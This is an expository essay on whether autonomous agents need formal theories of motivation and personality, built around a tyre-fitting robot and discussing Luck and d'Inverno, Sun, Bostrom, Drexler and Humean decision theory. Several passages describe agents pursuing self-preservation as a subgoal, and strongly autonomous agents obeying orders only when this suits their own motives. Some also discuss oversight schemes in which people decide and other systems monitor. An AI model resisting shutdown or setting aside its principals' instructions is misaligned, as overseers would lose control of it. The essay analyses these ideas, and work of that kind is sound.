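# Do autonomous artificial agents need formal theories of motivation and personality?

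## What do motivation, personality, autonomy and formal theory mean here?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it, without a person directing every step. Warehouse robots, characters in simulations and language-model systems that write and test software for hours are all called autonomous agents. Their builders have borrowed two words from psychology to describe them. Motivation is whatever makes an agent act and choose one action over others. Personality is whatever makes its behaviour recognisably its own. Psychologists have not agreed on one exact meaning for either word.

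Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether autonomous agents need formal theories of motivation and personality, meaning accounts exact enough to compute with. Some of the disagreement is about the machines, but much of it arises because "autonomous", "motivation", "theory" and "need" each have several senses, and a claim that is true in one sense is often false in another.

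### A robot that fits tyres

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, describe a robot on a car production line that helps distinguish the basic terms. The robot has three motivations: achievement, which means fixing tyres onto cars; hunger, which means keeping up its power; and self-preservation, which means avoiding breakdowns. Normally, it generates the goal of attaching a tyre and works through the subgoals. If its power runs low, it may drop that goal and generate the goal of recharging. If it is about to overheat from working too long, it generates the goal of pausing.

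A motive is a lasting disposition that gives rise to goals and affects how the agent pursues them. Keeping the battery charged is one of the robot's motives, and it is present even at full charge, when it produces no goal. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about, such as this tyre being on this wheel or the robot being docked at the charger. The motive remains after the robot completes a goal. Luck and d'Inverno distinguish the two differently. For them a motivation, unlike a goal, is never a describable state of the environment. Their example is greed, which may lead to the goal of robbing a bank but does not itself specify anything to achieve. This criterion fits greed better than it fits the robot, since "charge above 20 per cent" is as describable as any goal. Whether something outlasts particular goals therefore seems a safer test of whether it is a motive.

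A drive is a motive modelled as a quantity that rises and falls with the agent's state and situation. Psychologists traditionally used the word only for bodily needs. *Personality Theory*, a set of teaching notes by Boeree (2009), lists hunger, thirst and the needs for air and sleep among others, and traces hunger to glucose, insulin and other substances in the blood that the brain detects. For the robot, an engineer might simply set the recharging drive at 0.7 when the battery is 30 per cent full and at 0.9 when it is 10 per cent full. Drives don't have to be bodily needs, though. Curiosity can also be modelled as a drive by giving it a level and a rule for how that level rises and falls.

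Suppose the factory runs twenty of these robots, and month after month one leaves for the charger at 40 per cent while another carries on down to 15. The staff might call the early one cautious. Caution is then a trait, a dimension for comparing personalities, as extraversion is for people. Personality is the stable pattern in how one agent's conduct differs from another's across times and situations. *A model for personality at three levels* (Revelle and Condon, 2014), a draft by two psychologists, treats it as an abstraction that describes and explains the coherent pattern in a person's feelings, thoughts and desires as these result in behaviour. People with stable personalities still change from moment to moment, as Revelle and Condon point out, and trait theorists describe them by how often they act in various ways. The cautious robot likewise spends most of its day fitting tyres like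 the others.

Traits are not a safe guide to motives, for two reasons. First, as Revelle and Condon stress, differences within an individual need not have the same structure as differences between individuals. When a single robot spends more time charging, it has less time for tyres and its output falls. Across the twenty robots, however, those that charge more could also produce more, if the ones that charge early also stall less. A scale that ranks the robots correctly might therefore misdescribe what happens inside any of them. Second, the same trait can have different causes. A robot that charges early may weight its battery motive more heavily, or it may have a worn battery and the same program as its neighbour. Identifiability is the problem of whether the available data could distinguish between such explanations, and charging logs alone would not be enough here.

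### Autonomy, strong and weak

In the weak sense, an agent is autonomous if it works for a long time without further instructions. Examples are a robot that spends the weekend working through a list of cars the foreman left on Friday, and a coding program that runs overnight on an assigned task. In the strong sense, an agent is autonomous if it generates its own goals. The robot does this when it stops working on the cars to recharge, because recharging wasn't on the foreman's list.

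Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy in the strong sense as absolute, so an entity either has it or does not. Earlier work by Covrigaru and Lindsay, which they contrast with their own, allowed degrees of autonomy that depended on such things as the number of goals and the robustness of the system. Long unattended operation is not by itself evidence of strong autonomy, since a robot could run unattended for a month on goals that other people chose. A robot that generates its own goals might still need rescuing every hour. Calling those goals the robot's "own" is also questionable, because they may stem from a concern that an engineer installed, such as its concern for its battery.

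"Intrinsic motivation" is even more ambiguous, with at least three meanings. In psychology it means doing something for its own sake, but even there its meaning has changed. Van Lissa, Peikert and colleagues (2026), in *To Be FAIR*, trace the change in self-determination theory, one of the most widely cited theories in social psychology. The term originally covered only activities that people do for the satisfaction in them, but was later widened to include activities that meet basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness to others. A parent changing a dirty nappy is not intrinsically motivated under the original definition, because the task isn't enjoyable, but is under the wider one, because the task serves relatedness. Van Lissa and colleagues object that the wider definition lets the theory absorb evidence that might otherwise have refuted it.

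In machine learning, reward is the number that a learning agent receives after each step and learns to accumulate. Intrinsic motivation is reward computed from the agent's own learning or from the options open to it, rather than reward for the task. The tyre robot would have it if its designers rewarded improvement in predicting how a wheel nut turns, and it might then try odd angles that fit no tyres. Some agent theories use the phrase still more loosely, for any built-in drive. The robot's battery drive counts as intrinsic motivation only in this loose sense, so a result about one kind of intrinsic motivation does not by itself support a claim about another.

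### Four grades of exactness

A formal theory defines its terms and rules exactly enough for someone to derive or compute consequences without further interpretation. There are different levels of exactness, and the robot's recharging can illustrate each.

| Grade | The robot in one line | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal theory | The robot recharges when it is hungry enough. | How hungry, and what happens if it is also hot |
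| Formal specification | The robot has at least one motive, and its next actions are a function of its motives, its goals, what it perceives and its surroundings. | Which function |
| Equation with measurable terms | *h* = 1 − *b*/*B*, where *b* is the charge left and *B* the full charge, both in watt-hours; the robot recharges while *h* > 0.8. | How often it checks, and which need wins a tie |
| Running program | Every ten seconds the code reads the battery gauge, computes *h* and, if *h* exceeds 0.8, sends the robot to the charger or keeps it there. | Which of these details belong to the theory |

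Verbal theories leave more unspecified than their readers tend to notice. *From work stress to disease*, a paper on computational models of stress, gives the example of cognitive dissonance theory. The theory predicts that people's attitudes will change when they conflict with their behaviour, but not whether the change happens at a constant speed or levels off. Van Lissa and colleagues cite the phonological loop, the part of a well-known model of memory in which people hold words in mind by rehearsing them. Its verbal description is very clear, but still permits at least 144 different implementations, depending on how fast the information decays, the order of rehearsal, and other details.

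A formal specification removes ambiguity about what kinds of things there are and how they connect. Luck and d'Inverno wrote theirs in Z, a notation based on set theory that programmers use to describe a system before they code it. From a specification like theirs, one can derive that an agent without motives is not autonomous, but not when the robot will recharge. Luck and d'Inverno concede that they have not addressed how motivations generate goals, which is the central problem.

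An equation goes further than a Z schema only if its terms refer to something that people can measure. A quantity in watt-hours meets this condition, but a symbol for "curiosity" with no way to measure it does not. *What Makes a Good Theory*, an essay on theory-building, urges scientists to avoid "pseudo-formalism" and make clear what the terms of a formalism mean and what they are for. Guest and Martin, in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, count mathematics, flowcharts and Z alike as specification. The distinction between a Z schema and a measurable equation matters more for agents than it does in their scheme, because only the equation can be used to work out when the robot goes to the charger.

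Guest and Martin use a pizzeria's offer of two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch to explain why it helps to go on to write the program. People learn the formula for the area of a circle at school, but many are surprised that the single pizza is bigger than the two together, at 254 square inches against 226, because they had been counting pizzas. People who agree on a formula may not all be applying it, whereas a computer will apply the formula it is given.

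### Exact and still a poor theory

A program has to specify every detail, including those on which its author has no view. *Enhancing Methodological Rigor for Computational Cognitive Science* (Roberts and Beal, 2009) calls the parts that an author would defend as theory "core tenets" and the arbitrary remainder "ad hoc residuals". A model's success should depend on the core tenets. If it depends on the residuals, the theory has explained very little, even though the program is exact.

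The recharging rule in the table shows how this happens. Taken literally, the rule sends the robot to the charger when its charge falls below 20 per cent and releases it as soon as the charge is back at 20. The robot leaves, drops below 20 again, and turns round. Any programmer would add an instruction to stay until the battery reaches, say, 90 per cent. That instruction isn't in the theory, but it largely determines how long the robot charges and what its working day looks like. Psychologists had the same problem when modelling people. Revelle and Condon recount that an early mathematical theory of action, in which a person always does whatever they have the strongest tendency to do, produced "chatter", in which activities stopped as soon as they started. Its users had to add time lags to prevent this.

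Sometimes a residual decides the main conclusion. Nowak and May had simulated the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Their players stood on a grid, and the highest scorer in each neighbourhood took over the square. Cooperators and defectors persisted together indefinitely, which another researcher, Sigmund, took as evidence that territory favours cooperation. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran the scenario on a 99-by-99 grid with a single defector in the middle. When all players updated at the same instant, they got the published pattern. When players updated one at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. The original result therefore could not rest on territory alone, because it also depended on the timing of updates, which was a convenience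 of the program. The reruns do not show that cooperation must collapse, since they concern one scenario and Huberman and Glance found more cooperation when players acted on out-of-date scores.

Other models have the same problem. *Replicating complex agent based models, a formidable task* (2017) reports that rebuilding an existing model on two widely used software platforms produced different trends, which led to different conclusions. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt another published model twice and found weaknesses in the original that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This is why *Implementations are not specifications*, a paper on models of the mind, warns against confusing a model's implementation with its specification.

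As a remedy, Roberts and Beal propose writing several programs that share the core tenets but differ in everything else, then checking whether the result stays the same. For the robot, one version could check the gauge every minute instead of every ten seconds, and another could reverse the order in which the code compares heat and charge. If the robots then behave quite differently, the theorist has to take a position on the detail that was changed.

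### Needed for what?

Someone who asks whether agents need a theory of motivation may only be asking whether agents need motives. An agent can have a motive that nobody has a theory of, just as people got hungry and ate long before anyone measured insulin. Even when the question is about theory, the theory could serve four different purposes.

A formal theory might define autonomy. To decide whether the tyre robot is autonomous in the strong sense, we need a clear concept of a motive, and a specification can supply one without using numbers.

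A formal theory might help engineers build the robot. The need is less obvious here, because an engineer can write the 20 per cent rule without any general theory, or train the robot by reward without ever writing down a motive. Luck and d'Inverno intended their framework as a basis for implementation, but they left open the step from motives to goals, which the builder of such a robot has to fill in.

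The equation might predict what the robot does. A shift manager who wants to know how many of the twenty robots will be charging at three in the morning could use it, or could average last year's logs and ignore motives. The two methods can give different predictions when something changes. *Bridging the gap between complexity science and clinical practice*, which applies formal theories to psychiatric patients, distinguishes models that only organise data from theories that can simulate an intervention. If the factory fits larger batteries, the manager can put the new value of *B* into the equation, but last year's logs cover only the old batteries.

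Finally, it might give other people grounds to trust the robot. A safety inspector deciding whether staff may work beside the robot needs some reason to expect it to behave acceptably in untested situations. A good record on ordinary shifts is weak evidence of how it will behave in the rare moment when finishing a tyre conflicts with stopping to cool down. A theory of how the robot's motives trade off could supply that reason, if the theory is true and the inspector can check it. A thermal switch that cuts power to the arm whatever the program is doing could also supply one, without any theory of motivation. The answer may therefore be yes for one of these jobs and no for another, and a proof that strong autonomy requires motives would not help the inspector decide whether staff can safely work beside the robot.

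## Does an autonomous agent need motives of its own?

Luck and d'Inverno argue that strong autonomy requires motives, based on how they distinguish objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object is anything that has attributes and can act, in a very broad sense of acting. A coffee cup, for example, is white and stable, and it can hold liquid. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, even someone else's, so the cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee and goes back to being an object when it serves nobody. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which allow it to generate its own goals.

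In the compact notation of Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, the hierarchy takes three lines of Z:

```
Object == [Entity | capableof ≠ {}]
Agent == [Object | goals ≠ {}]
AutonomousAgent == [Agent | motivations ≠ {}]
```

The bar means "such that" and {} is the empty set, so the middle line defines an agent as an object with at least one goal.

Luck and d'Inverno use "agent" broadly enough to include a cup, whose goal comes from the coffee drinker. Few people would use the word this way, but doing so makes it easy to ask where each goal came from. An ordinary program's goal comes from a programmer, who weighed time, cost and simplicity while writing it and can change the goal by changing the code. Luck and d'Inverno count the program as an agent, but only the programmer as an autonomous one.

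Luck and d'Inverno use a regress argument to conclude that an autonomous agent must have motivations. An agent that is not autonomous adopts its goals from another agent. If that agent also adopted them, they must have come from a further agent, and so on. The chain can't go back forever, so some agent must generate goals instead of adopting them. They hold that this agent generates its goals from motivations, which they call "non-derivative" because they do not derive from any further goal.

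Even if we accept every step, the argument establishes only that there must be at least one autonomous agent behind any chain of borrowed goals. That agent need not be the machine. When the foreman sends the robot to fit tyres, the chain ends with the foreman or his employer, however capable the robot is.

The formalism also barely defines motivation. In Z, writing a name in square brackets introduces a basic type, which asserts only that things of this type exist. Luck and d'Inverno introduce both attributes and motivations this way. They then define a goal as a set of attributes, but give motivations no further structure. In English, they define a motivation as a desire or preference that can lead to goals, but no line of the 1995 specification expresses this. The schema for an autonomous agent requires only that its set of motivations not be empty. The function that selects the agent's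 actions takes motivations as an input but need not use them. A machine that served somebody's goal and had the label "greed" in its memory would therefore satisfy the formal definition of an autonomous agent, even if the label had no effect on anything it did.

### From a motive to a goal

The 1995 paper left open how motivations produce goals, and the 1998 paper proposes a mechanism. It represents each motivation as a triple ⟨*m*, *v*, *b*⟩, where *m* is the kind of motivation, *v* is its strength and *b* records whether the strength is fixed. The tyre robot might have ⟨hunger, 0.7, False⟩, whose strength rises as the battery drains, and ⟨achievement, 0.5, True⟩, whose strength never changes. The agent could act on any motivation above some threshold, or only on the strongest.

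To get from there to a goal, the agent needs a store of known goals, which for the robot might be fitting a tyre, recharging and pausing. It also needs a function that takes its motivations, its current goals and a candidate set of goals from the store, and returns a whole number for how well satisfying the candidate goals would serve its motivations. The agent scores every possible set and adds the highest-scoring one to its current goals. A matching function scores the removal of goals, and the agent drops the set whose removal scores highest.

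Suppose the robot is fitting a tyre when its battery runs low. Recharging scores 7, pausing scores 2, and the two together score 6 because the pause would delay the charging. The robot therefore adds the goal of recharging. Since it can't fit tyres at the dock, dropping the tyre goal then scores 3 and keeping it scores 0, so the robot drops that goal and leaves.

These scores are hypothetical. Luck and d'Inverno specify the function's inputs and that its output is a whole number, but they give neither values nor a rule for calculating them. The triples do not appear in the Z schemas either, where a motivation is still a bare type, so nothing connects a hunger of 0.7 with a score of 7. The formalism also does not restrict which motive goes with which goal. In the 1998 paper, curiosity leads to the goal of avoiding obstacles. When Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe reuse the example in *Autonomy*,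 the motive is safety, which makes better sense.

"Generating" a goal also means retrieving an existing one. The robot can choose to recharge because that goal is already in its store, and Luck and d'Inverno do not explain how goals get there. A robot that met a problem nobody had anticipated would have no goal to retrieve for it.

The specification gives more detail on how agents adopt each other's goals. Suppose Anne is using a cup as a paperweight and Bill wants it for tea. He can try to use it without moving it, persuade Anne to release it, or just take it and risk a quarrel. But if Anne wants Bill to help her move a table, she has to persuade him. He is autonomous, so he adopts her goal only if no other set of goals in his store would serve his motivations better. He may also drop it later if that suits him better.

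A strongly autonomous robot would follow an order only when nothing else served its motives better. Luck and colleagues call strong autonomy potentially very dangerous in tank or missile control, and think other forms of control may suit safety-critical work better. Where people do want strong autonomy, they suggest that designers choose motivations that lead the agent to constrain itself.

### What else could end the regress?

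If designers can choose an agent's motivations, its goals may originate with them rather than with the agent. A critic of the philosopher Nick Bostrom complains in Communications of the ACM that Bostrom treats having a goal as having a will, even though people program the goals in advance. When a printer turns out one blank page after another, nobody concludes that its software has a drive to consume paper.

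The printer example is a good reason not to read motives into malfunctions, but a motive can come from outside an agent and still count. People did not choose their hunger, which came from evolution. If only self-made motives counted, people would not be autonomous either. Luck and colleagues can therefore consistently call an agent autonomous when engineers installed its motives.

This concession weakens the regress argument. The chain must end in something underived, but if that can come from outside, it could be a goal as easily as a disposition like greed. An engineer could give the robot one ultimate goal, to fit as many tyres as possible this month, and leave it to work out the rest. Aaron Sloman, whose work on motives Luck and d'Inverno draw on, moved in this direction. By their account, he first separated motives from goals and later distinguished underived goals from derived ones.

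The robot might not need hunger to keep itself charged. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with a goal in the future usually has a reason to stay around to pursue it, even if it places no value on its own survival. A tyre robot that could plan a month ahead would charge itself because it couldn't fit tyres with a flat battery. Bostrom dislikes calling such subgoals "drives", since nobody says that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them helps with many of their aims. On most shifts, the robot that plans would behave the same as the robot that gets hungry. But on the day before it was scrapped, the planner would have no reason to charge more than it needed to fit its last tyre, while the hungry robot would charge as usual.

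A separate hunger motive can still be useful as a shortcut for a robot that can't plan that far. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) similarly argue that wired-in behaviour demands less thought and works well in recurring circumstances, but makes the agent less flexible when circumstances change.

The regress argument also depends on the premise that a goal comes either from another agent or from the agent's own motivations. Evolution is not an agent and has no goals, yet it gave animals theirs. Training might do the same for a machine, in which case the regress would end in a process that has no goals. So far, people have usually supplied at least the final aim. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, developing its own way of evaluating the game. It found moves that no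 human had taught it, but people had given it the aim of winning from the start.

Some would say that there is no need to look for an origin of motivation. They define motivation as whatever part of an automaton's total state determines its behaviour, in animals and machines alike. Every working robot and every thermostat then has motivation, and the question of whether agents need it becomes trivial. Luck and d'Inverno come close to this view in 1998. They observe that when the same stimulus produces different responses, the cause must be a difference inside the agent, and they attribute that difference to its motivations. This attribution follows only if every state that changes behaviour counts as motivation, which is broader than their own definition. For example, a robot that has learned where the charger is will turn a different way from the same spot because its knowledge has changed.

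For agents with some control over themselves, however, the deflationary definition adds that their motivational state includes an evaluation of what would probably happen if they acted in one way or another. Evaluation requires a criterion. Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, reach a similar position from biology. They argue that an animal needs pain to protect its body only if it can choose freely between actions. Pain then gives priority to avoiding damage while leaving the animal able to do something else. The thermal switch on the robot's arm is like a reflex and needs no motive, but if the robot is free to finish the tyre first, it needs some way to weigh the heat against finishing the tyre.

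An agent that chooses therefore needs a standard for choosing. This is a much weaker requirement than having human-like motives, and either the agent or someone else could set the standard.

### When nobody can foresee the goals

Ron Sun, the cognitive scientist who developed the Clarion model of the mind, thinks that agents need far more than this. He wants them to have intrinsic motivation in the loose sense of built-in drives, which include food and water as well as curiosity, fairness, honour, belonging and power. One of his two arguments is that when an environment is too complex or uncertain to predict, nobody can easily specify from outside everything an agent should want, so its wants have to come from within. Sun sometimes calls this necessary and sometimes only highly desirable.

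Sun is right about particular goals, since nobody could list every goal that a taxi driver will have in a year, from making way for an ambulance to finding a route round a burst water main. But the premise can't apply to motives in general, because the primary drives in his own theory are largely hard-wired. His argument has to be that a designer can foresee a short list of general motives and let the particular goals arise from them. That seems sensible, and better suited to surprises than a store of ready-made goals.

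A general instruction can do much of what a motive does, though. In a driverless taxi, the passenger names a destination and the car works out the route, the turns and the split-second swerves. Chai and Railton use this example to show why machines need latitude. They add that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. That is enough freedom to handle most surprises, because they affect only how to reach the destination.

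Skill at forming subgoals stops being enough when the assigned goal no longer makes sense. Suppose a taxi's passenger collapses on the way to the airport. The taxi should no longer be driving there, and skill at forming subgoals will only get it there sooner. It needs a priority that ranks above the destination, such as the passenger's safety, or it needs to call someone. A taxi with a phone link can do that, but a machine that is out of contact for hours has to carry its priorities with it, and for such machines Sun's argument is persuasive. Even then, the priorities need not resemble ours. A robot searching a collapsed mine has to weigh the survivors' air supply against its own battery, and it is hard to see what a desire for power or honour would add.

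Chai and Railton lend Sun some support by noting that agents in nature revise their ultimate ends as well as their plans. Their reason is again that wired-in responses are inflexible. Drives are more flexible than reflexes, but a fixed list of drives is also wired in, so the reason for preferring Sun's drives to fixed responses is also, to some extent, a reason against the drives.

### Knowing what moves a machine

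Sun's other argument is about trust. In a fundamentally unpredictable environment, he reasons, we can be sure only of another agent's stable needs and preferences. To trust someone fully, we have to understand what motivates them. Humans also evolved a tendency to trust others whose motives are like their own. Sun concludes that machines with human-like motives could earn real trust, rather than the limited trust people now place in robot vacuum cleaners.

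This argument runs together the claim that agents need motives and the claim that other people need to understand them. The second can be true of a machine whose only goal came from its manufacturer. In fact, such a machine may be easier to understand. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a highly intelligent machine would aim at, and only one of them relies on human likeness:

| Basis for prediction | What one would have to know | How it could fail |
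|---|---|---|
| Competent design | Which goal the designers set | They may not have managed to build it in stably |
| Inheritance | Whose brain the machine copies | Copying or later enhancement may corrupt the motives |
| Common means | Which subgoals serve almost any final goal | The machine may not recognise those subgoals |

An industrial robot's design is the obvious basis for trusting it, and such trust does not require the robot to have any needs beyond its assigned task.

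We can understand an agent's motives without trusting it. Trust depends more on what the motives are than on whether they are stable or familiar. If we know that a colleague is reliably greedy, we can predict what he will do with an open cash box, so we lock it. Sun's list of drives includes dominance and power. A robot that faithfully reproduced them might be easy to understand and still be unfit to take charge of a hospital ward.

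The evolved tendency to trust those who resemble us is a poor guide outside the group in which it evolved. Bostrom argues that all human minds, even those as different as Hannah Arendt's and Benny Hill's, are close together in the space of possible minds. People also attribute minds far too readily, as when they remark that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate. A robot's maker could gain customers' trust by labelling a component "fairness", whether or not it worked as fairness does in people, but the label alone would give them no reason for that trust.

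Bostrom's discussion of why an agent might change its own goals contains a better version of Sun's argument. An agent that others can't trust to keep a bargain will miss out on bargains. It could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let its partners verify that it has done so. That inspection would give them a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its resembling them. But this requires a method for checking what goals a machine has, which is harder than building in a drive.

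### Intelligence without fixed ends

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one beach. If so, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out for itself what is worth pursuing, without anyone having to supply its motives.

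The thesis depends on what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom does not dispute that, but replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and that for predicting what an agent will do, planning ability matters more than whether its ends are reasonable. A critic who thinks intelligence includes seeing which ends are worth having therefore means something else by the word. To refute the thesis, the critic would have to show that no one can be a superb planner without that insight.

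David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would support Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them. He also admits some limits. A very simple system may not have the memory for complex motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

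If intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals, they must come from something else, such as a designer, a training process, a copied brain or an accident. A builder who wants an agent to have good goals can't expect them to appear as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom notes that his orthogonality thesis does not imply that installing them will be easy, since it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

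It also leaves open whether an intelligent system must have final goals at all. The technologist Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that it need not. In his view, people expect intelligent machines to want things because every intelligence they have known evolved. Animals that did not keep themselves alive left no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else about animals. Machine learning developers instead adjust a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on training tasks, and they keep the designs and data that produce useful systems. Neither step rewards a system for continuing to exist. By default, this process produces what Drexler calls responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing rather than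 to survive in the wild.

Drexler does not think this makes AI safe. Systems selected to please people may do serious harm by doing so, as social media feeds do when they maximise engagement. He also acknowledges that language models learn from text by people who wanted to survive and gain power, and may reproduce those patterns. Reinforcement learning or an architecture that maintains goals could have similar effects. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently.

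In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version states that AI systems can and do act in goal-directed ways, and claims only that organism-like survival drives do not emerge by default from current methods. That narrower claim is easier to defend than the original title, but it is still uncertain, because training can produce a trait that developers never rewarded directly if it helps with tasks they did reward. Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation shows how this could happen in a system that pursues long-term goals. Drexler accepts the reasoning but points out that it applies only to systems that act on final goals rather than merely thinking about them.

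Drexler proposes to keep most systems out of that category by dividing up the work. Some systems would draft plans, others would help people evaluate them, people would decide, and further systems would carry out limited tasks and monitor the results. The regress would then end with the people who decide, and no machine would need a motive of its own. One workable arrangement of this kind would be enough to refute the claim that all highly capable AI must become dangerously autonomous. But even if such an arrangement is possible, companies may not choose it, especially for work they want done unsupervised.

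The idea that a machine could want nothing is hardest to defend when the machine carries out long tasks unattended. A contributor to *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes doing something without wanting that thing from doing it without wanting anything at all. People can plan how to destroy the world without wishing to destroy it, but it doesn't follow that a planner could have no wants. It is plausible that wanting correlates with the ability to solve long tasks if "wanting" means only that a system keeps steering towards a result and finds ways round obstacles. A coding agent that works for a week on an assigned program would want the program finished in this sense, and could hardly complete it otherwise. But it would have adopted that goal from whoever assigned the work, so by Luck and d'Inverno's definition it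 could finish the program without being autonomous.

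## Do belief, desire and utility amount to a theory of motivation?

Philosophers have a simple account of how an agent chooses, in which the agent desires something and has a belief about how to get it. Decision theorists make this account exact by replacing the desire with a number, called utility, and the belief with a probability, then calculating which action is best. The result is a theory of how to choose given what one wants. Whether it is also a theory of motivation depends on how much such a theory should explain about the wants themselves.

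### A desire and a means-end belief

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Michael Smith (1987) defends the view, which goes back to Hume, that a motivating reason for an action consists of a desire for some result and a belief that the action would bring it about. The tyre robot rolls to the dock because it wants a charged battery and believes that the dock will charge it. Neither the desire nor the belief alone would give it a motivating reason to go there.

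The theory leaves out some of what explains behaviour. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate Smith's distinctions with a drunk who is standing on someone's foot. He has a good reason to get off, because he is hurting the other person. His motivating reason for staying is that he wants to hurt that person and believes that staying will do so. His drunkenness explains why he thinks this is the best way to hurt them, but it isn't one of his reasons for staying.

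Smith distinguishes beliefs from desires by what happens when they conflict with what the agent perceives. When an agent sees a bare wheel, a belief that the tyre is on the wheel tends to disappear, whereas a desire that the tyre be on it tends to persist and disposes the agent to put the tyre there. Smith also uses this distinction to argue for the theory, on the grounds that having a motivating reason means having a goal, having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and only desires are such states.

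By this test, an entry in the robot's memory that reads "tyre on wheel three" works as a belief if the program deletes it when the camera shows a bare wheel, and as a desire if the program keeps it and moves the arm to fit the tyre. The setting on a thermostat is then a desire too, so an agent needs very little to satisfy the Humean theory. The theory also does not separate motives from goals, since "desire" covers both the robot's lasting concern for its battery and its aim of fitting this tyre to this wheel.

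*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) defends the Humean view against a case in which belief seems to override desire. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. Lewis replies that we can be moved by cold desires, such as wanting to hire the best candidate, as well as by warm ones, such as wanting Neiss for a colleague.

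That is a plausible description of the vote, but the reply can be overused. If every choice proved a cold desire for whatever the person chose, no choice could count against the theory. Smith's test helps somewhat, because a real desire to hire the best candidate should persist and affect other behavior, such as how carefully you read next year's applications.

### Could a belief about what is good be enough?

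Suppose that believing something to be good were enough to make a rational agent want it. Someone who built such an agent would then need to give it only true beliefs about value, and the right desires would follow. Lewis stated this idea as an equation and tried to refute it:

*V*(*A*) = *P*(*Å*)

Here *A* is a proposition, such as that Meane gets the job, and *V*(*A*) is how strongly the agent desires it, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Å*, pronounced "A-halo", is the proposition that *A* would be good, and *P*(*Å*) is the probability the agent gives it. An agent who is 70 per cent sure that hiring Meane would be good should therefore desire it to degree 0.7.

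Lewis also assumes that learning that *A* is true does not change how desirable *A* is. If the equation holds both before and after the agent learns *A*, then *P*(*Å*) must equal *P*(*Å* given *A*). So learning that Meane has the job must not change the probability that hiring him is good.

An agent can satisfy this condition and then break it just by learning something. Suppose that Meane may or may not have the job, that hiring him may or may not be good, and that you give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. The probability that hiring him would be good is then 1/2, whether or not you suppose that he has the job. A reliable colleague then tells you that either Meane has the job or hiring him would be good. This rules out only the combination in which neither is true, so the other three now have a probability of 1/3 each. The probability that hiring him would be good has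 risen to 2/3, but given that he has the job, it is still 1/2. Lewis concluded that nobody can follow the equation and also revise their beliefs by the standard rules of probability.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, a manuscript on Lewis's argument, rejects his added assumption. As *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out, Lewis worked within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is usually understood as how welcome the news of it would be. The proposition that Meane either gets the job or doesn't is never news, so its desirability is constant. Jeffrey's theory also makes it an average:

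*V*(*A* or not-*A*) = *V*(*A*)*P*(*A*) + *V*(not-*A*)*P*(not-*A*)

As you become certain that Meane has the job, *P*(not-*A*) falls to zero and *V*(*A*) approaches that constant. The desirability of *A* therefore changes as you learn that *A* is true.

This removes a premise from Lewis's proof but does not save his equation. The same manuscript gives a counterexample to every version in which things are simply good or not good. Broome (1991) offers a more promising thesis in *Desire, belief and expectation*. He holds that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which depends on how good the thing might be and how likely it is to be good. Broome thinks that both Humeans and their opponents should accept this thesis.

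Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, find another way round the proof. Lewis keeps the proposition *Å* fixed while the agent's probabilities change. But if "Meane's appointment is good" means something like "I approve of Meane's appointment", the proposition it expresses depends on the agent's attitudes and can change with them, so the proof fails. This version would be of little use to someone building an agent, however, because a belief that reports the agent's approval cannot be the source of that approval.

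None of these repairs explains how an agent gets its first desire. Neil Sinhababu defends a strong form of the Humean theory, on which reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. On this view, the robot can reason from wanting charge to wanting to be at the dock, but a robot that wants nothing cannot reason its way to a first desire. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says his earlier book was wrong about how far reason can criticise desires, and he looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent. The structure of desire plus belief is therefore more settled than the question of where desires come from or which ones an agent ought to have.

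### Turning preferences into numbers

A desire and a belief explain why the robot might recharge, but it also has a reason to fit tyres. To compare the two, decision theorists calculate expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the formula:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *Cr*(*s*) *U*(*s*ₐ)

The expected utility of an action *a* is a weighted sum of the utilities of what would happen if the agent did *a* in each possible state of the world. The weight for each state *s* is *Cr*(*s*), the agent's degree of belief that the world is in that state.

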